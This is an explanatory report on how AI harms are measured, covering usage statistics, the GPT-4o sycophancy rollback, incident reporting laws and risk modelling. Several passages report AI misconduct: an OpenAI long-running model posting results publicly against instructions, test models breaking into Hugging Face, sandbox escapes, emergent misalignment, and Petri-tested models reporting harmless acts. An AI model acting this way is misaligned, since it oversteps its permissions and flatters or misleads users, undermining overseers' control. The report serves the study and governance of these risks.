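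OpenAI warns that its estimates may "change materially" as its methods improve. The difficulty is the same as in screening for a rare disease. Even a very good test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, because there are so many more healthy people to make mistakes about. If a classifier's error rates are known, researchers can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

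Suppose a classifier flags 0.07% of users and detects 80% of real cases. If it wrongly flags one unaffected user in 10,000, the true rate is about 0.075%, or 600,000 people a week. If it wrongly flags five in 10,000, the true rate is about 0.025%, or 200,000 people. A change in the false-alarm rate that would be trivial for a common condition reduces the estimate by two thirds. (The error rates here are invented, and OpenAI may already have corrected its figures in some such way.)

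Experts can check for false alarms fairly easily by reading a sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases are harder to count. If 0.02% of unflagged users had signs of psychosis, reviewers would have to examine about 5,000 of them to find one. The experts may also disagree. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were desirable agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

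Changes over time may be more trustworthy than the totals, because an error that affects two measurements equally largely cancels out. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in recent real use. Separately, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The two percentages have different baselines, so they can't be compared directly. Both indicate that ChatGPT's responses improved, but they don't measure whether its users became healthier.

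### What conversation records leave out

A chatbot company rarely learns what a user did after a conversation. The man with the aching arm might have thanked the chatbot and gone to hospital an hour later, and his conversation would still look like a success. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a fundamental limit of Clio, which analyses conversations but not their effects in the world.

Usage records also can't show what would have happened without AI. As OpenAI points out, mental health symptoms exist in every society, so some of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania would have had them anyway. ChatGPT might have worsened some people's symptoms and persuaded others to see a doctor, but records of ordinary use can't show how often either happened. The MIT and OpenAI studies of emotional reliance had the same problem.

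A trend in usage records does not show what caused it. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in conversations with user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but different kinds of people may also have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. A company could test whether the new models caused the increase by randomly giving people different versions.

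Usage records leave out people who are affected by a system but never use it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that her partner is abusive and she leaves him, the records contain only her side. A job applicant whom an employer's AI ranked last may not know the system exists.

The published studies also leave out some users. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their published results, and the ChatGPT analysis described in the Harvard Gazette excluded minors. Excluding business customers matters more for systemic risk. Hospitals, banks and employers often use AI through business accounts or applications built by other companies, so a study of consumer conversations could miss all 1,000 clinics.

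### Monitoring data as a poor basis for comparison

Once two companies publish rates of harm, people will want to know which chatbot is safer. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data collected for monitoring or regulation often cannot support such comparisons, even when the data are accurate. In their example, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report "disengagements", occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. A company testing on quiet suburban roads may report fewer disengagements than one testing in a crowded city centre, even if its cars are no better.

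Lin and colleagues identify several problems with such comparisons. The event may be a poor proxy for safety, since a cautious driver who takes over early adds to the count. The count may also reflect how much a system is used, because a larger fleet has more opportunities to crash. Companies may operate in different conditions, or differ in which events they detect and report. A national crash register, for example, can contain unverified or duplicate reports, and does not adjust for miles driven.

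The disempowerment study shows how much conditions could matter for chatbots. Suppose two chatbots behave identically, with a problem in 1% of software conversations and 8% of relationship conversations. One has nine software conversations for every relationship conversation, and the other has equal numbers of each. Their overall rates are

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7% and 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.5%

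The second looks more than twice as harmful only because of what people use it for. A single chatbot could likewise appear to become more harmful over time as its users change.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are even less comparable, because Anthropic's are percentages of conversations and OpenAI's are percentages of weekly users. If everyone had 20 conversations a week and problems occurred at random, a rate of 0.076% per conversation would affect about 1.5% of users each week. If the same few people had problems in every conversation, the same rate would affect only 0.076% of users.

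Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators start with the claim they want to support. Before interpreting any data, evaluators would specify what they are measuring, how much use the rate is based on, the conditions of that use, how events are recorded and who controls the data. Waymo's analysis of 7.14 million miles without a human driver comes closer to this standard because it counted miles as well as crashes and compared the crash rates with those of human drivers. The proposal can't replace data that a company never collected, so developers would have to decide what to record before release.

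### Outside access to usage data

Waymo could do that analysis because it had the mileage data, but it also had an interest in the result. AI companies are in the same position. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports researchers' complaints that companies publish only the data they want others to see. One of them, Anka Reuel of Stanford, says there is "no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations with AI.

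*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares the access that different groups usually have to AI systems. A company's own teams have full access to its models and training data. Regulators and trusted auditors may get partial access, such as to documents or logs. Other researchers can normally only send a system messages and study the replies, which doesn't show how millions of other people use it.

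Companies have commercial reasons to keep usage data private. Stein and colleagues note that competitors could use figures for each industry or region to find customers. They add that making some of this data public might be good for competition, so disclosure that hurts a company does not always hurt the public. Publishing misuse statistics could also help attackers, or tempt companies to look less hard for misuse.

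Privacy is a stronger objection because users have the most to lose. Annamalai and colleagues tested a copy of Clio in the laboratory and found that it could leak medical details from artificial conversations despite its layered protections. They favour formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness to limit how much the results can reveal about any one conversation. Urania, a system with this kind of guarantee, protected these details considerably better, but its summaries of AI use were less complete.

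*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, using Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), and gave the researchers only descriptions and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, but it could not block unwelcome findings. It later published the data.

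The outside teams asked questions that Anthropic says it would not have thought of. Stanford's group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

The arrangement limited how well the researchers could check their results. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that if a question asks a model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one, however minor. The descriptions also tend to make ordinary behaviour sound worse than it is. Anthropic therefore advises against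 using these open-ended categories to measure how common a harm is. The main rates in the disempowerment study avoid this particular problem because they come from fixed ratings that include "none".

Before publication, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic accepts that a stronger attack is possible but considers it impractical. The audit is good evidence about the data from these three studies but weaker evidence about a larger programme with more researchers, where an attacker would have more to gain.

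The pilot is also far from fully independent. Anthropic chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and had the final say over which data to share. It withheld or edited groups covering less than 5% of the conversations it reviewed in each study, mostly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards. It found the process slow and expensive, and has not yet decided how far to expand it.

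Users could also donate their conversations, which Stein and colleagues suggest as a way to respect privacy. These volunteers may be as unrepresentative as those in experiments, but researchers could later ask them what they did with the chatbot's advice.

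## Incident reports and open-ended searches for unknown risks

A classifier that rates chatbot conversations can count only the harms someone has specified. People have usually discovered unforeseen problems less systematically, when users complained about a new release, staff noticed odd behaviour in a model that had done well on its tests, or researchers came across one problem while studying another.

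### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the problem got past its checks. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

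Before the release, OpenAI had several sources of evidence:

- **Fixed tests** of skills such as maths, coding and conversation generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users**, who tried the new version in ordinary use, suggested that they liked it.
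- **Hands-on sessions** with expert testers produced some unease. A few testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT because its metrics were good, despite a vague worry about it. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users found that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

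By Sunday, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was misleading because people often like answers that agree with them. Thumbs-up ratings therefore counted flattery as a success in both training and the trial.

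OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so their unease about this one may look like a clearer warning in hindsight than it was at the time. If that happened with half of all updates, unease alone would be a poor reason to cancel one, though it would still justify spending another day finding out what was bothering them.

Researchers had already described sycophancy, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o, so it was not strictly an unknown risk. The incident showed that the company's release process did not measure a risk its staff knew about. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the other results looked good.

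OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) contains two of the new measurements. On a fixed set of messages that might provoke flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, a reduction of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones.

These similar reductions suggest that the fixed test tracks real use fairly well. However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If similar graders produced all these scores, the graders could all miss the same problems. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

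### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem the company found before any public release. OpenAI had built a model to work for very long periods without help, and the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem. The company then let a limited group of staff use the model under monitoring.

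The model sometimes took unauthorised actions to finish its task. In one case, it was told to report results only inside the company, but it also posted them to a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. This behaviour came from the same persistence that made the new model useful. Earlier models usually gave up when they met an obstacle, so OpenAI's existing tests had not captured it.

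Some of the failures were visible only over a whole session, because each action could look acceptable while the sequence led to something no one would have approved. A test that scores actions one at a time can miss such failures, just as a test of single conversations would have missed the spam operation that Anthropic found with Clio.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it to alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

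OpenAI also found that when the model did better on the new tests, it behaved more safely in real use, which is good evidence for the tests' construct validity. The replay is weaker evidence because it covers only situations that had already gone wrong, so it gives little indication of how well the safeguards would work against a new kind of failure.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter thezvi, praises the pause and the candid report but thinks OpenAI mainly got better at catching the model's attempts and did not remove its tendency to make them. On this view, early warnings help only if developers use them to fix the underlying problem. The criticism seems partly right. Training the model to remember instructions did address one cause, but OpenAI did not publish how often the retrained model still attempted such actions, which would settle the question.

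Testing can also cause harm directly. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, models taking an internal test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

### Searches without a fixed target

Developers can also search deliberately for unforeseen problems. The oldest method is exploratory red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave without working from a list of failures. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic asked 324 crowdworkers to red-team language models on subjects of their choice. In 38,961 attempts, the workers elicited outputs ranging from offensive language to more subtly unethical answers.

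The red teamers only had to suspect in advance that someone could talk the model into behaving badly. But they looked for what they considered harmful, and they worked in short sessions. A crowdworker who gets warm praise from the model for a bad idea may not count it as a successful attack. If red teamers sort their findings by type, though, they produce the counts needed for a Good–Turing estimate of how much remains unseen.

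Automated auditing hands much of this work to AI models. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works in three steps:

1. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an AI agent that discovers wrongdoing at the company where it works.
2. An auditor model acts out the situation with the model under test. It plays the user, invents the results of any tools and changes its approach as the conversation develops.
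3. A judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and flattery, so that researchers can read the most worrying ones first.

Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models with 111 descriptions. Some models tried to report "wrongdoing" to outsiders even when the act was plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. The researchers had to suspect that models might behave oddly when they found apparent misconduct, and had to choose which qualities to score, but they did not have to predict that models would report harmless acts.

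Researchers can test how well an auditor searches by planting flaws for it to find. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent running hundreds of exploratory conversations had discovered 7 of the 10 behaviours that its researchers had planted in test models. With only ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 35% to 93%. The researchers had also thought of these flaws in advance, so the agent might do much worse on flaws that nobody has imagined. An auditor built on a model like the one it is testing may also share its blind spots.

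Other discoveries happen by chance. Betley, Tan and colleagues found the behavior described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) while studying whether models can describe habits they acquired in training. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when asked questions unrelated to programming, it also gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

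The researchers then changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The code was the same, but the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests the model had learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

Researchers could find this result without suspecting it beforehand, but only by asking the model about things other than code. A benchmark of code security would have shown only that the training had worked.

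Grouping real conversations by similarity, as Clio does, is another way to search without a fixed target.

### What incident databases can show

When a released AI system harms someone, people who weren't involved can learn about the failure from an incident report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection started in 2020, gathers such cases mostly from news stories. One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm exists, and a developer can turn it into a test. Several similar cases from different places may point to a common cause if the reports name the model.

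A database can't show how often a harm occurs. The number of reports depends on at least three things:

reports = uses × rate of harm × share of harms that someone reports

Suppose a database contains 50 reports of chatbots giving dangerous advice about medicines. If people asked a billion such questions and reported 1% of the harms, the rate is five harms per million questions. If they asked ten billion questions and reported half of the harms, the rate is 0.01 per million. The same 50 reports are consistent with two rates that differ by a factor of 500. (All these figures are invented.)

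Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a rise in reports may only reflect wider use or more interest from journalists.

Companies also decide what to disclose. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed cases of their models escaping containment. It warned that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no such incidents. Days later, Meta disclosed a case of its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Ranking the companies by reported incidents before then would have penalised the two that were most open.

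Incident reports work best for harms that happen at a definite moment and are obviously connected to AI. Journalists can describe a chatbot that recommended a poison, but they are much less likely to notice that thousands of people have become slightly lonelier, or that 1,000 clinics have made the same mistake.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Laws can fill some of these gaps by requiring developers to report. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

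- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

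The first three categories require actual harm. The fourth, which covers deception, can include a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) notes that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was broader than California's law as first drafted. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, an event could count as an incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and a spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that had not yet led to harm. Lawmakers amended the act in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance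 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a clause on deception that closely matches California's, with the same exception for evaluations.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", as the Act defines it, to report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to comply. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A developer must also analyse the root cause of the incident and report any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

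| | Deadline | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only some cases of deception outside a test |
| New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The clause on deception is similar to California's |
| EU | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Only as supporting data about a serious incident |

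The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. In California, a "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with certain weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evades human control. A medical chatbot that led 1,000 clinics to miss an outbreak would meet none of these three conditions, however many people died. GPT-4o's flattery would probably not have been reportable either. The EU's list is wider and includes serious harm to mental health, as well as the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is injured.

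California's reporting duty is narrow. At a hearing in August 2026, a state official said the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported. OpenAI later asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. This would make some near misses reportable, but only of one kind.

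Reporting to a government also doesn't mean other developers learn from the incident. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its emergency services office will publish an anonymised summary each year, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Secrecy makes sense when a report describes an unfixed security weakness, but a summary may leave out the details another company would need to write a test.

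Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, including reports of near misses, and published them with identifying details removed. People who report an honest mistake also get some protection from penalties. AI companies might report more near misses under similar terms, but their reports would be harder to anonymize because only a handful of companies could have written them.

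### When the first incident cannot be undone

The main objection to learning from incidents is that an incident has to happen first. This is tolerable when a chatbot flatters people for a few days, but not if the first failure of a certain kind kills thousands of people or puts a dangerous system permanently beyond anyone's control. A report on such a failure, however accurate, would come too late to be useful.

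The usual reply is that serious accidents rarely come without warning. If near misses are much more common than disasters with the same cause, one will probably happen first. Suppose there are *m* near misses for every disaster, they occur in random order, and people notice a share *d* of them. Then

chance of noticing a warning before the first disaster = *md* / (*md* + 1)

If there are 100 near misses per disaster and people notice every one, the chance of noticing a near miss before the first disaster is 99%. If they notice only one in 50, it falls to 67%. Better monitoring and a duty to report near misses could therefore help a lot. The formula assumes that the ratio of near misses to disasters stays the same as models improve, which is uncertain, and Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about early warnings apply too.

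Releasing a system to a few people first limits the damage and gives the developer time to act, but it gives early warning only if someone is looking at the right evidence. OpenAI noticed the failures of its long-running model while only some of its own staff had access. It had also given the GPT-4o update to a small number of users first, but it drew the wrong conclusion because it was measuring their approval.

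Even then, a developer could do everything right at each stage and still not encounter a systemic harm until nearly everyone had adopted the system.

Governments face a similar problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. It supports California's approach of making companies produce more evidence for future laws, but says the state still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

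This approach is sensible for harms that people can stop and repair, which probably include most of those that chatbots cause today. For irreversible harms, developers need protections that work before the first incident, such as keeping a dangerous system isolated or not building it. It is hard to know in advance which harms are irreversible, because even a small mistake can be hard to take back. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results to the public contest, the company quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. No harm came of this, but it would be just as hard to take back a dangerous discovery, or a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

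## Expert judgement, scenarios and risk models

Researchers cannot cause a catastrophe in order to study it, and an incident report would come too late to prevent it. For harms that have not happened yet, or that must never happen, governments and developers have to reason about how they could come about. They write scenarios, ask experts for estimates and combine the estimates in a risk model, a calculation of how likely a harm is and how much damage it would do.

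Risk modelling comes from nuclear power and aerospace. In 1975, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities into a risk estimate for the whole plant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to examine how far this approach can work for AI.

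### How a risk model works

A simple risk model takes four steps:

1. *Draw the path.* Analysts start with a source of risk, such as a new capability, and trace the events that would have to follow for someone to be harmed. They can also start with the harm and work backwards.
2. *Estimate each step.* They give every event on the path a probability, using test results, historical records or expert judgement.
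3. *Combine the steps.* They multiply the probabilities, then multiply the result by the size of the harm if they want the expected damage.
4. *Carry the uncertainty through.* They give each step a range as well as a best guess, and work out how uncertain the final answer is.

To find out how much risk an AI system adds, analysts can estimate the risk twice, once without the system and once with it.

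Suppose a health ministry wants to know how likely 1,000 clinics using the same chatbot are to let an outbreak spread. The numbers below are invented, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Step | Best guess | Range | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new infection reaches the country this year | 10% | 5–20% | Records of past outbreaks |
| The chatbot misreads the early signs | 1% | 0.5–2% | Tests with simulated patients |
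| Clinicians follow its advice | 40% | 20–80% | A field study |
| No hospital or laboratory notices in time | 5% | 0.5–50% | Expert judgement |

The best guesses give

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.00002

or one chance in 50,000 each year. If such an outbreak would kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 a year.

Multiplying the four lowest values, and then the four highest, would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Analysts usually use a Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer picks a random value for each step, favouring those near the best guess, and multiplies the four values together. It repeats this thousands of times. With these estimates, about 90% of the results would fall between one in 670,000 and one in 3,700.

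Nearly all of that spread comes from the last step. If the ministry learned the exact values of the other three, the range would still run from one in 500,000 to one in 5,000. If it learned only the value of the last step, and it matched the best guess, the range would shrink to between one in 170,000 and one in 15,000. The ministry would therefore learn very little about the overall risk from a better benchmark for the chatbot, and more from a drill that tested whether laboratories could spot an unfamiliar infection.

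The uncertainty also raises the mean of the simulated results to roughly three times the best guess, because a few of the results are very high. A ministry that reported only "one in 50,000" would therefore understate the expected harm.

### Where the estimates come from

Jackson and colleagues find problems with every source of data for AI risk models. Benchmarks don't show how often anyone would use a capability, and incident records often omit AI's role. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will also get harder to tell what attackers could have done without it.

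Risk modellers use expert judgement to fill gaps in the evidence. For one set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, they took scores from two hacking benchmarks and asked experts how using an AI with a given score would change an attacker's chance of completing each stage of an attack. Answering requires knowledge of both cyberattacks and AI, and Jackson and colleagues report that few people know both well. Generalist forecasters with good track records might help, but it is unclear whether their skill extends to such technical questions.

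Some modellers have also asked language models for estimates in place of experts. This costs little, and some studies have found that the models' answers correlate well with human answers. But it is circular, because the models estimating the risk are the same kind of system as those that may cause it. Several models could agree on a wrong estimate because they share a blind spot.

Experiments can check parts of a risk model. Researchers can give beginners a hacking challenge, let some of them use an AI system, and compare the difference in success rates between the two groups with the experts' estimate for that step. This could replace the model's weakest guess with a measurement, though it would not validate the whole model.

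### Missing links and missing risks

Most current models treat the steps as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An infection strange enough to mislead the chatbot may also mislead a laboratory. If the chance that nobody else notices rises from 5% to 50% whenever the chatbot is wrong, the risk in the example rises tenfold, to one in 5,000. The number of possible links also grows quickly, from ten pairs of steps in a five-step model to 45 in a ten-step model.

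Bayesian networks, which let the probability of one event depend on others, can represent such links. But standard versions can't represent feedback loops, which many systemic risks involve. When arXiv limits submissions, or a bank sells because others are selling, the response changes the conditions that caused it. Analysts can add time steps or simulate the people and institutions involved, but each addition needs more numbers that nobody has measured.

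A larger problem is that a model includes only the paths someone has drawn. Any path left out counts as zero risk, so workshop participants thought many current methods give something like a lower bound on the total risk. The ministry's model has no row for patients who borrow the chatbot's phrases, and running more simulations would not add one.

Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but no one can check an AI risk model's estimates this way, because the catastrophes it covers have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Analysts can test whether the estimates stay stable when the model's inputs change, but stability does not show that they are correct.

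These gaps matter most for the risks that ordinary tests also miss. Jackson and colleagues limit their paper to cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and some aspects of loss of control. They leave out job losses and algorithmic bias, but note that some of the same questions may arise there. Modelling a risk as a chain of events works better for an attack with distinct stages than for a slow change in how people work or relate to each other, which may have no clear beginning and no agreed measure of damage.

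*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) covers the whole process around such models, from planning to mitigation. It sorts the open problems into three classes: those where experts disagree about the science, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where organisations fail to apply accepted methods. Most AI standards date from when systems had narrow purposes. A developer of a general-purpose model must also consider unintended uses, but methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software around it.

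According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Doing so would be a fairly easy improvement, though it would mainly uncover risks that somebody already understands. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that an area may have few listed problems simply because researchers have hardly explored it.

Even a poor risk model can support some decisions. In the ministry's example, halving any one of the four probabilities halves the risk, whatever their true values. The ministry could therefore compare the cost of halving each one without knowing whether the risk is one in 5,000 or one in 500,000. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If all the models rank the same protection first, that ranking is useful even when their total risk estimates disagree. Proving that a risk is below a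 legal limit is much harder, because it requires an upper bound on the risk.

### A survey of 76 experts

Experts can also judge protective measures directly. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts to assess 27 measures that developers could take against four broadly defined areas of systemic risk, and 76 replied.

Eight measures stood out because many experts thought they would work in every area and experts often included them among their ten preferred measures. Depending on the area, 62% to 87% of experts agreed that independent audits before release would reduce the risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. For incident reporting and sharing security information, agreement ranged from 70% to 91%.

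This is a sensible guide to what to try first, but weak evidence that the measures work. The researchers told the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well. Real laws can fall short of this assumption, as California's narrow duty to report incidents does.

Also, three quarters of the invited experts did not reply. If 61 of the 76 respondents (80%) favoured a measure, support among everyone invited could be anywhere from 20% to 95%, depending on what the other 227 thought. The extremes are unlikely, but people who support regulating AI may have been more willing to fill in a survey about it.

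The experts' opinions are not independent either, since they read many of the same papers and attend the same conferences. The formula for the effective number of AI forecasters applies to people too. If the errors of 76 experts had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), they would be worth about

76 / (1 + 75 × 0.2) ≈ 5

independent experts. Comparing companies that adopted audits early with those that adopted them later would provide better evidence, at least for harms common enough to count.

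### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice turns many of these methods into voluntary commitments for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, available on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, was drafted on the assumption that the underlying legal duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Besides the four compulsory risks (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control), companies that sign the Code must look for other risks that meet the Act's definition of "systemic". A company starts with the broad types of harm in that definition, such as harm to public health, and lists possible risks, taking into account incidents, near misses and data from systems in use. The Code's examples include risks to economic security, public mental health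 and democratic processes, as well as concentrated power. The company then decides which risks to keep based on factors such as how fast each harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

For every risk on that list, the company must write scenarios, evaluate the model, build a risk model and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must not proceed until it has reduced them.

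This process covers far more than the four compulsory risks, but the company decides what to add. The Act's definition narrows the choice further, and might exclude the mistake shared by the 1,000 clinics. The Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on a definition.

Developers' public documents show clear progress on the four compulsory risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the Code, covers all four, as does the compliance framework described in Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. Developers also sometimes look beyond the minimum. Anthropic's separate policy on catastrophic risks covers the automation of research, including AI research, which the Code lists as a possible source of risk but not as a compulsory category.

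It is harder to judge how well they search for unfamiliar risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared developers' safety frameworks with the Code in November 2025:

| Developer | How it looked for unknown risks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No set procedure for finding new areas of risk before release, but red teaming and rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
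| OpenAI | Red teaming, other adversarial testing and rewards for reported flaws |
| Google DeepMind | A commitment to keep assessing whether severe risks may arise in other areas |
| Meta | Workshops where experts suggest new catastrophic outcomes or scenarios, followed by new assessments |
| xAI | No specific procedure, but an emphasis on more realistic tests |

The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Meta's workshops seem the most likely of the methods in the table to identify a new category of harm, because rewards for reporting flaws mostly attract people who look for familiar kinds of failure. But Meta's framework covers only catastrophic and irreparable outcomes, so the workshops would probably leave out a slow decline in people's skills.

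These frameworks change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the five developers in the table had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions.

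Regulators also need staff to look for new risks. When the Commission published the final Code, the experts who had led work on the safety chapter warned that staff at the EU's AI Office were too busy with urgent deadlines to monitor the latest AI developments. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

### Safety margins for risks nobody has named

The Code requires a company to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, much as engineers build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people get around. It must be "appropriate", but the Code doesn't specify how large it should be. The margin applies to risks the company has identified, so the Code leaves open how much to allow for unidentified ones.

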